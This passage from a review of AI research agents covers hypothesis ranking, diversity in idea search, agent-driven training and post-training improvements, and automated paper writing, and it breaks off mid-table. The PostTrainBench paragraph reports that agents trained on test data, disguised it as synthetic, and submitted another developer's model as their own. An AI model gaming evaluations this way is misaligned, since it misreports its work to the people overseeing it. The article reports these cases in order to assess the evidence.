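After the comparison, A's rating changes by K × (S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose A has 1,400 points, B has 1,200, and K is 32. A's expected chance of winning, E_A, is then 76%. A gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it loses, so an upset changes the ratings more than an expected result.

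An Elo rating therefore measures how often the judge prefers a hypothesis to others in the tournament, not whether the hypothesis is true.

### Rising ratings and laboratory results

Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, and divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten groups by when they appeared. The best Elo rating and the average of the ten best both rose from the earliest group to the latest, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually received higher ratings than those of other models and the experts' own best guesses. But Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth. Ratings would also rise if later hypotheses merely became more detailed or more persuasive to the judge.

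The experts' opinions favored Co-Scientist less clearly than the Elo ratings did. On 11 of these goals, experts ranked the output of four systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, close to the 2.5 expected if the experts had no preference. They gave its hypotheses 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Some newer reasoning models also came close to Co-Scientist's Elo ratings with much less computing, so using a stronger model may be a more efficient way to improve hypotheses than running a longer tournament.

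Laboratory tests give evidence that doesn't depend on the judge:

| Hypotheses tested | Number tested | Number that showed the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs chosen by experts from the 30 top-ranked candidates | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence for this use | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |

The leukaemia tests used cells in a dish and the fibrosis tests used small lab-grown liver tissues, so neither shows that a treatment would work in patients. One of the three successful drugs in the first row, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily treated leukaemia patients, though Co-Scientist proposed it for patients at an earlier stage.

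KIRA6, the one success among the new leukaemia drugs, varied in potency across leukaemia cell lines. It reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in one line, compared with 180 nanomolar in non-leukaemia control cells. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was less potent against them than against the control cells.

These experiments support the claim that Co-Scientist can propose useful hypotheses, but they provide little evidence on whether longer tournaments produce better ones. Experts chose what to test from hypotheses near the top of the rankings. Researchers would also have to test lower-ranked hypotheses to find out whether a higher rating means a higher chance of success. The samples are also tiny. With one success in three, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

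Another case gives more direct evidence about the ranking. Researchers had worked out, but not yet published, how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist the question and minimal background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their main finding, that the DNA uses the tails of different bacteria-infecting viruses to reach new hosts. This is a striking success for the ranking, but it is one case, and the researchers already knew that the question had a good answer.

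The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) says that few idea-generating systems have laboratory support of this kind. It argues that an Elo tournament adds no new kind of evidence and only amplifies the judge's preferences, so a biased judge produces rankings that look certain but are wrong.

### Duplicates and the loss of variety

The same budget can also go into generating more hypotheses, but many may be repeats. In 2024, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing. They included the titles of all earlier ideas in the prompt and asked the model not to repeat them. They converted each idea into a vector and removed any that was too similar to another. Only about 5% remained, or roughly 200 per topic.

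Duplicates greatly reduce the benefit of sampling. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of 4,000 different ideas is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. If only 200 of the 4,000 are different, the best is on average about 2.7 above the mean, and the other 3,800 calls to the model would not have improved the result.

*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) links this lack of variety to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the small models it tested, almost all answers to an open-ended question had the same meaning. Voting therefore helped little on these questions, although it added 8.5 points on maths problems. Raising the temperature restored some variety but lowered quality by more than voting could recover.

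Evolutionary search can produce more varied ideas. In *EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a model revises research ideas using retrieved papers and combines ideas that complement each other. This raised the diversity score from 0.24 to 0.55 and the novelty score from 0.1 to 0.4, with similar quality scores. All these scores are automatic, so it is unclear whether experts would see the same improvement.

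#### Hot and cold pools in EvoDiverse

Even if the model produces varied candidates, selection can remove the variety. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, explain why with a simple model. Let h(x) be the error of candidate x, so that lower is better, and let β be the strictness of selection. If a search starts with equal numbers of all candidates and only selects among them, then after n rounds the share of candidate x is proportional to

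exp(−n β h(x))

Suppose two groups of hypotheses start out equally common, with errors of 0.3 and 0.4. With β = 1, the better group outnumbers the other by 2.7 to 1 after 10 rounds and by 148 to 1 after 50. If the scores are accurate only to within 0.1, the search has by then almost eliminated a group that may be just as good. With β = 0.2, the ratio after 50 rounds is still only 2.7 to 1, but the search concentrates slowly on the best candidates.

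Their system, EvoDiverse, runs both kinds of search together. A "cold" pool selects strictly and refines its best candidates, while a "hot" pool selects loosely and explores. The terms come from parallel tempering, a sampling method used in physics. Copying candidates directly between the pools would work badly because most candidates from the hot pool would score too low to survive in the cold one, and candidates from the cold pool would soon dominate the hot one.

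EvoDiverse therefore proposes to swap one candidate from each pool and accepts with probability

min(1, exp(−ξ (β_cold − β_hot)(h_hot − h_cold)))

where h_hot and h_cold are the errors of the two candidates, and ξ represents how far selection has already gone. If the hot pool's candidate is better, the swap always goes ahead. With β values of 1 and 0.2 and ξ = 10, the chance is 45% if the hot candidate's error is 0.1 higher, and 2% if it is 0.5 higher. In practice, nobody knows ξ, so the system adjusts it during the search to keep the acceptance rate at roughly 30% to 50%.

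In a search for molecules that block the protein JNK3, EvoDiverse ended with about 90 sufficiently different candidates, compared with about 50 for a standard evolutionary search with the same budget. Its ten best candidates also had a higher average score, 0.74 compared with 0.66. On a second protein, both methods averaged 0.82, while two pools that never exchanged candidates averaged 0.85. Raising the language model's temperature in a single pool gave worse scores than the standard search on both proteins.

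The two pools share one budget, so each gets fewer tests. The method might be even more useful with an unreliable model judge, because it would keep alternatives that the judge had slightly underrated. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, because every task they tried had a program to score the candidates.

### Searching for detail and for surprise

A hypothesis detailed enough to test in a laboratory involves many choices. A chemist might need to specify the catalyst, solvent and temperature as well as the general reaction. A search that changes one detail at a time can get stuck, because a better catalyst may look worse until the solvent changes too.

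*MOOSE-Chem2* (2025) addresses this with a search that settles the general idea first and adds detail in stages. This order makes the judge's scores change more smoothly from one candidate to the next, and the search found better hypotheses than one that worked on every level of detail at once. The hypotheses that the model preferred were also closer to those of experts. Repeated judgments from the strongest model guided the search better than judgments from a mixture of models.

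*AutoDiscovery* (2025) replaces the judge's opinion of a hypothesis with a measure of surprise. It compares the model's belief in a hypothesis before and after the model sees evidence from a dataset. In the simplest case, if the belief changes from probability p to probability q, the Bayesian surprise is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A change from 20% to 90% gives a surprise of 1.15, while a change from 80% to 90% gives only 0.04. A tree search then looks for hypotheses with high surprise.

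Across 21 real datasets, AutoDiscovery made 5% to 29% more discoveries that surprised the model than competing methods with the same budget. About two-thirds of its discoveries also surprised human experts. Searching this way is better than relying on opinion alone, because it tests every hypothesis against some data. But a surprising result can also come from a mistake in the analysis or a quirk of one dataset, so a search for surprise may find more such results as its budget grows.

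### Combining candidates instead of choosing one

A pool of candidates often contains a much better answer than the one the judge picks. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) measured this for text written to suit a particular person, using nine datasets. The best draft, identified by comparison with reference texts, kept improving as the pool grew from 1 to 64. Reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer, recovered between −5% and 23% of the gap between the best draft and an average one. The negative figure means that the chosen draft was worse than a single random sample.

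*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model from Thomson Reuters, describes similar results from a study by Davide Romano and colleagues. They compared several ways of using the same amount of computing on open-ended professional tasks. Choosing one candidate answer with a reward model recovered about 15% of the gap between the average answer and the best one in the pool. Fusion, in which the model reads several candidates and writes a new answer from them, recovered about 40%. If the average answer scored 60 and the best scored 80, choosing would reach 63 and fusion 68.

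Even fusion stopped improving early. The standard set-up uses four model calls, three to generate candidates and one to combine them. Doubling the number of calls to eight gave no further gain on four of the five groups of tasks tested. Further training was also more efficient than fusion. A single attempt by the trained Thomson model averaged 71.9, slightly more than the 71.2 its base model reached with fusion, and used about a quarter of the compute.

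Combining answers may work less well for scientific hypotheses than for legal or tax questions. *To aggregate or Not to Aggregate?* found that it recovered 48% and 57% of the headroom on two kinds of task, but only 21% in medical reasoning without tools. Even when the models had tools, their medical answers more often gave competing interpretations of a case than partial work that could be combined. Rival hypotheses have the same problem. If one attributes a disease to a virus and another to a genetic fault, a blend may be worse than either.

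### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues had 79 researchers review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested what these ratings were worth. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The average scores out of 10 were:

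| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1 and 2 points on all four measures, while the human ideas lost noticeably only on the overall score. The difference in losses was statistically significant on every measure. Si and colleagues found that reviewers who could see the experiments considered more factors and noticed weaknesses in the AI ideas that reviewers of the written proposals had missed.

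It is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones. The difference was significant on most measures when Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, but not when they counted each of the 43 projects once. The second test is safer because reviews of the same project aren't independent. Researchers also spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours versus 113, although reviewers scored both sets of projects nearly the same on code quality and faithfulness to the idea.

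Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better. But it is harder for a newer model to fix the problem of judging ideas before anyone tries them. Experts' scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. So even a judge that imitated human experts perfectly would be poor at predicting which ideas work.

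An alternative is to carry out more of the ideas, but the average project cost about $2,700 in pay alone at the study's rates. Ideas about AI are easier to test than ideas about leukaemia, because the experiment is itself a program that a research agent may be able to write and run.

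## Can research agents improve the parts of an AI system?

Research agents have improved the low-level code that runs on chips, the recipes for training models, the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the methods for using a finished model. Such an improvement speeds up AI development more when the improved part accounts for a larger share of the total work, and when people would have taken longer to find the improvement themselves.

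### Chip code and data centres

One of AlphaEvolve's earliest uses was in running Google's data centres. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a job takes all of a machine's free processors, the machine's spare memory goes to waste. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the function that ranks machines for each job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The function AlphaEvolve found is

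score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg picks the available machine with the highest score. The last two terms favour machines on which the job would use both resources in equal shares. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 16 GB has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 2 free processors and 32 GB scores −5.5, because the job would take every processor and leave 24 GB stranded.

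The team scored candidate functions in a simulator of Google's data centres and checked the best one on recent workloads that the search hadn't used. The new function beat the one Google already had, and Google adopted it across all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

A gain can shrink a great deal between a component and the whole system, as when AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of one kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. If a part takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

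1 − f + f/s

With s = 1.23 and a saving of 1%, f is about 5%, so even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%. The same kind of limit applies to TTT-Discover's record kernel, which speeds up one operation in one type of model.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, the code for a central operation in language models, by up to 32.5% on graphics chips. Compilers had already optimised this code heavily, and engineers rarely edit it by hand. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the design of a TPU, Google's AI chip. Software used later in the design process independently found the same inefficiency, so this change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

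Novikov and colleagues reported that by May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next TPUs. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had taken people months. For Google, the engineering time saved may matter as much as the faster code. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. That gain is far bigger than the 1% for Gemini, but the announcement doesn't describe Klarna's starting code, and it is easier to double the speed of code that specialists haven't already spent years tuning.

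### Training recipes

A training recipe is the set of choices that control how a model learns, such as how large its updates are and how they shrink during training. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, tested whether an agent could improve one. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes his program, autoresearch, which gives a coding agent 630 lines of training code for a small language model, a single score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

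In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied them all to a larger but still fairly small model. Its training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, 11% less than with Karpathy's own code. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried autoresearch overnight on company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments.

Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to tune models automatically. AutoML mostly relies on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose what to try. Karpathy answered that these methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. These abilities do widen the range of changes a search can reach, but an agent that has them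 may still spend its time adjusting settings. An 11% gain is consistent with both Karpathy's view and his critics'.

#### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a harder comparison because many people have competed in it. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers such contests useful because the task resembles real AI research and the history of records shows roughly how much human effort each gain took. By April 2026, the list of records credited four recent ones to AI agents. A year earlier, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al.) had found that models struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints.

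In one track of the contest, entrants can change only the optimiser (the rule for turning a model's errors into changes to its weights) and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company ran two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on this track for two weeks. They carried out about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

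That is a 2% reduction in steps, but the reduction in time may be smaller. This track doesn't limit running time, so a recipe with fewer steps can take longer if each step needs more computing.

The agents also had a lot of help. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or fixating on one method. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions, despite instructions to continue, and sat idle for about 22 hours of its first run. Codex rarely stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Both built on methods that human contestants were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

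In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated the experiment without giving the agents internet access, so they couldn't look up human records. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, and some runs lasted more than a week. All of them started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the human record by then was 2,600.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
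|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in May with the human records to draw on. Without them it reached only 3,234, though it also had much less time. Fable 5 went far beyond the May results on its own, so the newer model relied less on people's latest work.

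The ranking is approximate because two runs with the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, and the company continued only the most promising runs.

Almost every model found the same good ideas, and the strongest models stood out by running better experiments. A small improvement is hard to tell from random variation between training runs, so the strongest models repeated borderline tests with different random starting points. They also retested old failures after the rest of the recipe had changed, and one late retest saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but helped together. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea when a bug in their own code had caused the failure.

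No run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the cause is the contest or a limit of the models. The company also cautions that methods from this kind of contest may not work in full-scale training, which is a problem for any search that relies on small experiments.

### Post-training

Training on a large body of text produces a "base" model, which can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions. Post-training teaches it to answer questions, use tools and reason through problems. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do post-training. For each task, an agent had ten hours on a single H100 chip to raise the score of a base model, with up to 4 billion parameters, on one test. The agent had to find its own data and write its own training code. Pairing four base models with seven tests gave 28 tasks. The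 human baseline was the official version of each model, post-trained by its developer.

The overall score is a weighted average, with weights proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

A test therefore counts for more if official post-training raised scores on it only slightly. For example, graduate-level science questions count three times as much as function calling, in which a model must write a correctly formatted request to a piece of software.

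The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones. Much of the rise from 7.5% may have been easy to achieve. Base models often fail because they put their answers in the wrong format, and they scored 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples.

Agents sometimes produce models that beat the official versions on narrow tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google needed a model that was good at many things, while the agent could raise one score at the expense of everything else.

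The agents used conventional methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and tried to improve the data and settings. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. In one run, Opus 4.5 chose a training set that would have taken more than 14 hours to train on. After the job timed out, the agent cut the data and restarted. It raised Gemma's score on a coding test from 0% to 37.3%, for $4.62 in model fees plus the cost of the chip.

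Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent | Official model |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School maths | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Coding | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition maths | 15.0% | 26.7% |
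| Creative writing | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 44.8% |

The base model averaged 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the gap to the official model. Opus 4.6 had closed just over a third of the gap in March, though that figure covers all four base models. Most of the remaining difference is in creative writing and competition maths. Organising the agent's work better also helps. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have raised PostTrainBench results, for example by separating planning, data preparation, training and evaluation into explicit stages.

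These scores are reliable only if cheating is caught. Rank and colleagues audited the runs with a language model, which flagged 23 violations in the later batch of agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. It sometimes copied test questions into its training data and labelled them as synthetic examples. Another agent failed to train a working model and submitted the official one instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent with the 89% result, trained three of the four base models on function-calling test data. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so the 89% run presumably passed the audit, but the auditor can make mistakes.

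Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers multiple weeks. They point out that Sol's 81-page system card, where OpenAI describes the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this. Weeks saved on a commercial model would be better evidence of faster AI development than a benchmark score. But the time saved depends on an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken, which outsiders can't check.

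#### Learning from a weaker teacher

Agents have also worked on an open research problem in post-training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had them look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered",

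PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak teacher's performance, S is the strong student's performance after learning from that teacher, and C is the student's full capability. If the teacher scores 60% and the student is capable of 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means that the student reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means that it reaches 79.4%.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the nine agents each had their own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared findings in a forum. They worked for 800 hours in total. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112 hours,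 so the agents' advantage came partly from doing more work, which was affordable at $22 an hour.

The agents' best method only partly generalised to new datasets and models. On two new datasets, Anthropic reported a PGR of 0.94 for maths and 0.47 for coding, the latter still double the human baseline (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). The main experiment used small Qwen models, with 4 billion parameters for the student and 0.5 billion for the teacher. The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production Claude model. The agents may have found a method particularly suited to those small models and datasets, since testing on only one pair of models does not select for methods that work on others.

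### Methods for using models

Agents can also improve test-time scaling. When a model answers a maths question by majority vote, rules determine how many solutions it starts, how long it continues each one and when it stops. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built AutoTTS, in which a coding agent designs these rules.

The agent writes a controller, a short program that chooses among five actions. It can start a new line of reasoning, continue an existing one, check what answer that line currently supports, abandon it, or give a final answer. The aim is to maximise

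accuracy − γ × computing cost

where γ sets the price of extra computing.

Running a language model to test every controller would be expensive, so Zheng and colleagues recorded the reasoning in advance. They collected 128 solutions to each problem from each of four small Qwen3 models and noted the answer each solution supported after every 500 tokens. They could then test controllers on these records without calling the models again. Over five rounds, Claude Code wrote controllers, found where they had wasted tokens or stopped too soon, and revised them. The search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90.

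The resulting controller has one setting, β, which determines how much computing it uses. At β = 0.5 it used 69.5% fewer tokens than a vote among 64 complete solutions, with almost the same average accuracy on two maths competitions that the search hadn't used. But a fixed vote among 64 is a weak comparison, because researchers had already designed an adaptive vote, which draws solutions one at a time and stops when one answer is far enough ahead.

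| Model size | Vote among 64 | Adaptive vote | AutoTTS, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23.2%, 914,000 tokens | 23.2%, 617,000 | 21.8%, 254,000 |
| 1.7 billion | 34.3%, 1,094,000 tokens | 34.3%, 594,000 | 38.6%, 344,000 |
| 4 billion | 60.1%, 1,128,000 tokens | 60.2%, 333,000 | 59.8%, 349,000 |
| 8 billion | 62.8%, 1,196,000 tokens | 62.8%, 486,000 | 61.1%, 379,000 |

Averaged over the four models, AutoTTS used about 35% fewer tokens than the adaptive vote. Its average accuracy did not fall, because a large gain on one model offset slight losses on the other three. On the 4-billion model, the adaptive vote was more accurate and used fewer tokens. At β = 1, AutoTTS used more tokens and beat all the hand-designed methods on three of the four models, but by half a point or less on two of them.

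The controller also worked outside the setting used for the search. On graduate-level science questions, it matched the accuracy of the 64-solution vote with 151,000 tokens instead of 510,000, while the adaptive vote needed 186,000. It also saved tokens with a model from a different family. It is still limited to questions with a short answer that several lines of reasoning can agree on.

People did much of the work that made this search possible. Zheng and colleagues chose the five actions, built the replay system and required the agent to derive all of a controller's settings from the single dial. In early trials without that rule, the agent added as many as ten settings and tuned them too closely to the search problems. In a direct comparison, dropping the rule cut token use by 84%, but average accuracy fell from 53.1% to 49.0%.

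### Tuning and new ideas

Most of these gains came from adjusting and combining known methods. In the speedrun, agents stacked published optimiser techniques, and in PostTrainBench they refined the data for a standard training method. AutoTTS is a less clear case. Zheng and colleagues believe people would have struggled to design its controller by intuition, because it coordinates several rules. For example, it uses both the strength of agreement between lines of reasoning and how that agreement is changing. However, people had defined the moves it could combine.

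Originality matters more for sustaining gains than for the value of any single gain. Tuning yields less as a recipe approaches its best settings, until a new method gives the agents something else to tune. In the speedrun, human contestants supplied the new methods. The agents' best result in May was 2,930 steps, and by August the human record was 2,600.

Models may soon supply more of the new methods, because the speedrun used older models than the ones behind OpenAI's mathematical proofs later in 2026. But success in mathematics doesn't guarantee new training methods, since experiments on training methods are noisy, while a proof checker gives an exact answer.

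### Do small gains add up?

The usual reply to doubts about 1% improvements is that agents can find a great many of them. Autoresearch is a good example. If its 20 changes contributed equally, each cut training time by only about 0.6%, but together they cut it by 11%. A hundred independent cuts of 1% each would leave

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

of the original training time, making training about 2.7 times as fast. At Google's scale, even one such cut frees a large amount of computing for other experiments.

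The calculation assumes that the gains are independent, and often they aren't. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove parts of its recipe and readjust the rest in May, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some earlier additions had become harmful. In August, Kimi K3 found that a new technique had made two parts of its previous record useless. Interactions can also help, as they did with Fable 5's pairs of changes. A total calculated by multiplying individual gains is therefore unreliable until someone tests the complete recipe.

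Agents can also find improvements that people would have found anyway. If an agent finds a 2% saving three months before engineers would have, AI development gains only three extra months of that saving. To speed up progress a lot, agents have to keep finding improvements faster than people would, or find ones that people would miss.

Current evidence on this point is poor. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) says the size of contributions such as AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover and the speedrun records is hard to judge against human effort, and warns that reporting is biased towards successes. Prime Intellect's August experiment is less prone to this bias than most, because the company published the results for every model, including one that never beat the starting recipe.

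## Can an agent carry out a whole AI research project?

An agent that tunes a training recipe starts with a question and a score to improve. An agent doing a whole research project also has to choose a hypothesis, design a fair test, judge whether the results answer the question, and notice when it should start again. No program can score most of these steps, so the evidence comes from people and models judging the finished work.

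### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026, works in four phases. In the first phase, it builds an archive of ideas in a field the user names, each with a rationale and an experimental plan. It searches an online database of papers and discards ideas too close to published work.

The second phase runs the experiments. An early version of the system modified a program that people supplied, while the later version writes its own code and improves it by tree search. Each node in the tree holds one experiment's plan, code, results and charts. If the code crashes, or if a model that can read images finds a fault in the charts, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it later. A language model picks which working nodes to develop further. The system first searches for a basic working prototype, then tunes the settings, runs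 the main experiments and finishes with ablations, which remove or change parts of a method to see which matter.

In the third phase, the system fills in a conference template section by section and spends up to 20 rounds looking for papers to cite. The fourth phase is the automated review, in which a model writes five separate reviews and combines them into a decision. Producing a paper takes from several hours to a little over 15 hours.

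For the test with human reviewers, Lu and colleagues gave the system the theme of a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomed papers on ideas that hadn't worked. The reviewers knew that an AI had written some of the 43 papers, but not which ones. One of the three AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 is a weak accept. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI, the company behind the system, says the paper scored higher than 55% of the human-written ones. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The paper reported a negative result, which suited this workshop better than most.

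At a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, about two out of three average papers would be accepted, and the chance of at least one acceptance would be 97%. The AI Scientist had one of its three papers accepted, which shows that it can reach this standard, but three papers are too few to show how often it does.

People also chose which papers to submit. At each stage, the team kept the most promising outputs. They checked that the idea fitted the workshop, that the code ran and did what the idea called for, and that the formatting was correct. Nobody edited the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would still have written the same three papers without this filtering, along with others and at a higher total cost. But someone would still have had to find those three. If one paper in 20 were worth submitting, a research group would have to read all 20 or trust an automated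 reviewer to pick it out.

The team's own researchers judged that one of the three papers met workshop standards and none met those of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. Common faults in the system's papers included underdeveloped ideas, code that didn't implement the idea correctly and inaccurate citations.

Kirgis and colleagues cite Zochi, a system from the company Intology, which reported that Zochi had passed a harder test by getting a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that papers are now cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce only those that are accepted.

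### Do more experiments make a better paper?

Lu and colleagues report that the AI Scientist writes better papers when it has more compute. They varied the tree search from 5 to 30 experimental nodes and had the automated reviewer score 30 papers at each budget. The average score rose with the budget but stayed between roughly 3.2 and 4.0 on a scale of 1 to 10. Running six times as many experiments therefore raised the average score by at most about 0.8 points, and even the highest average was well below a weak accept.

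This result depends on the lenient automated reviewer. Depending on the year, it accepted 45% to 52% of the papers that a leading conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. However, it also rejected fewer good papers than they did. The comparison is inexact because the human figures come from a different conference.

A reviewer this lenient is a poor filter for a system whose papers are mostly bad. If 5% of the papers deserved acceptance, only about 8% of those the automated reviewer accepted would deserve it. With the human error rates, the figure would be 13%, which is also low.

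Leniency alone wouldn't create a false trend, however. If the reviewer added a point to every paper, papers with more experiments behind them would still score higher by the same amount. The trend would be misleading only if extra experiments raised scores without making the research better. This could happen because the model that guides the tree search considers the quality of the charts, and a longer search also produces more ablations and charts to put in the paper. Better charts or additional results could impress a reviewer even if the main finding were wrong.

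Other AI reviewers have been easy to fool. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites adversarial tests in which they scored fabricated papers high enough for acceptance. It also cites an experiment in which rewriting a paper's prose changed its score, even though the reported content stayed the same. The workshop's human reviewers saw only three of the AI Scientist's papers, far too few to confirm that a larger budget helps.

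The same uncertainty affects *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), in which a coding agent chose its own questions and produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference level, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions. During development, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area also changed the kind of research the agent produced, so people still had some influence on its questions.

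### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the subject better than an AI reviewer or an overworked conference referee. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, to grade the result as they would a conference submission.

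They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Its aim was to build a detector that warns when new data differ too much from the data the model is working from.

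The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and hand tasks to subagents (further copies of a model with their own instructions). For each question, it had $3,000 in model credits, a separate GPU budget, web access, and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues extended to six when the drafts fell short. It could get feedback from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

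The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Data-shift detector |
|---|---|---|
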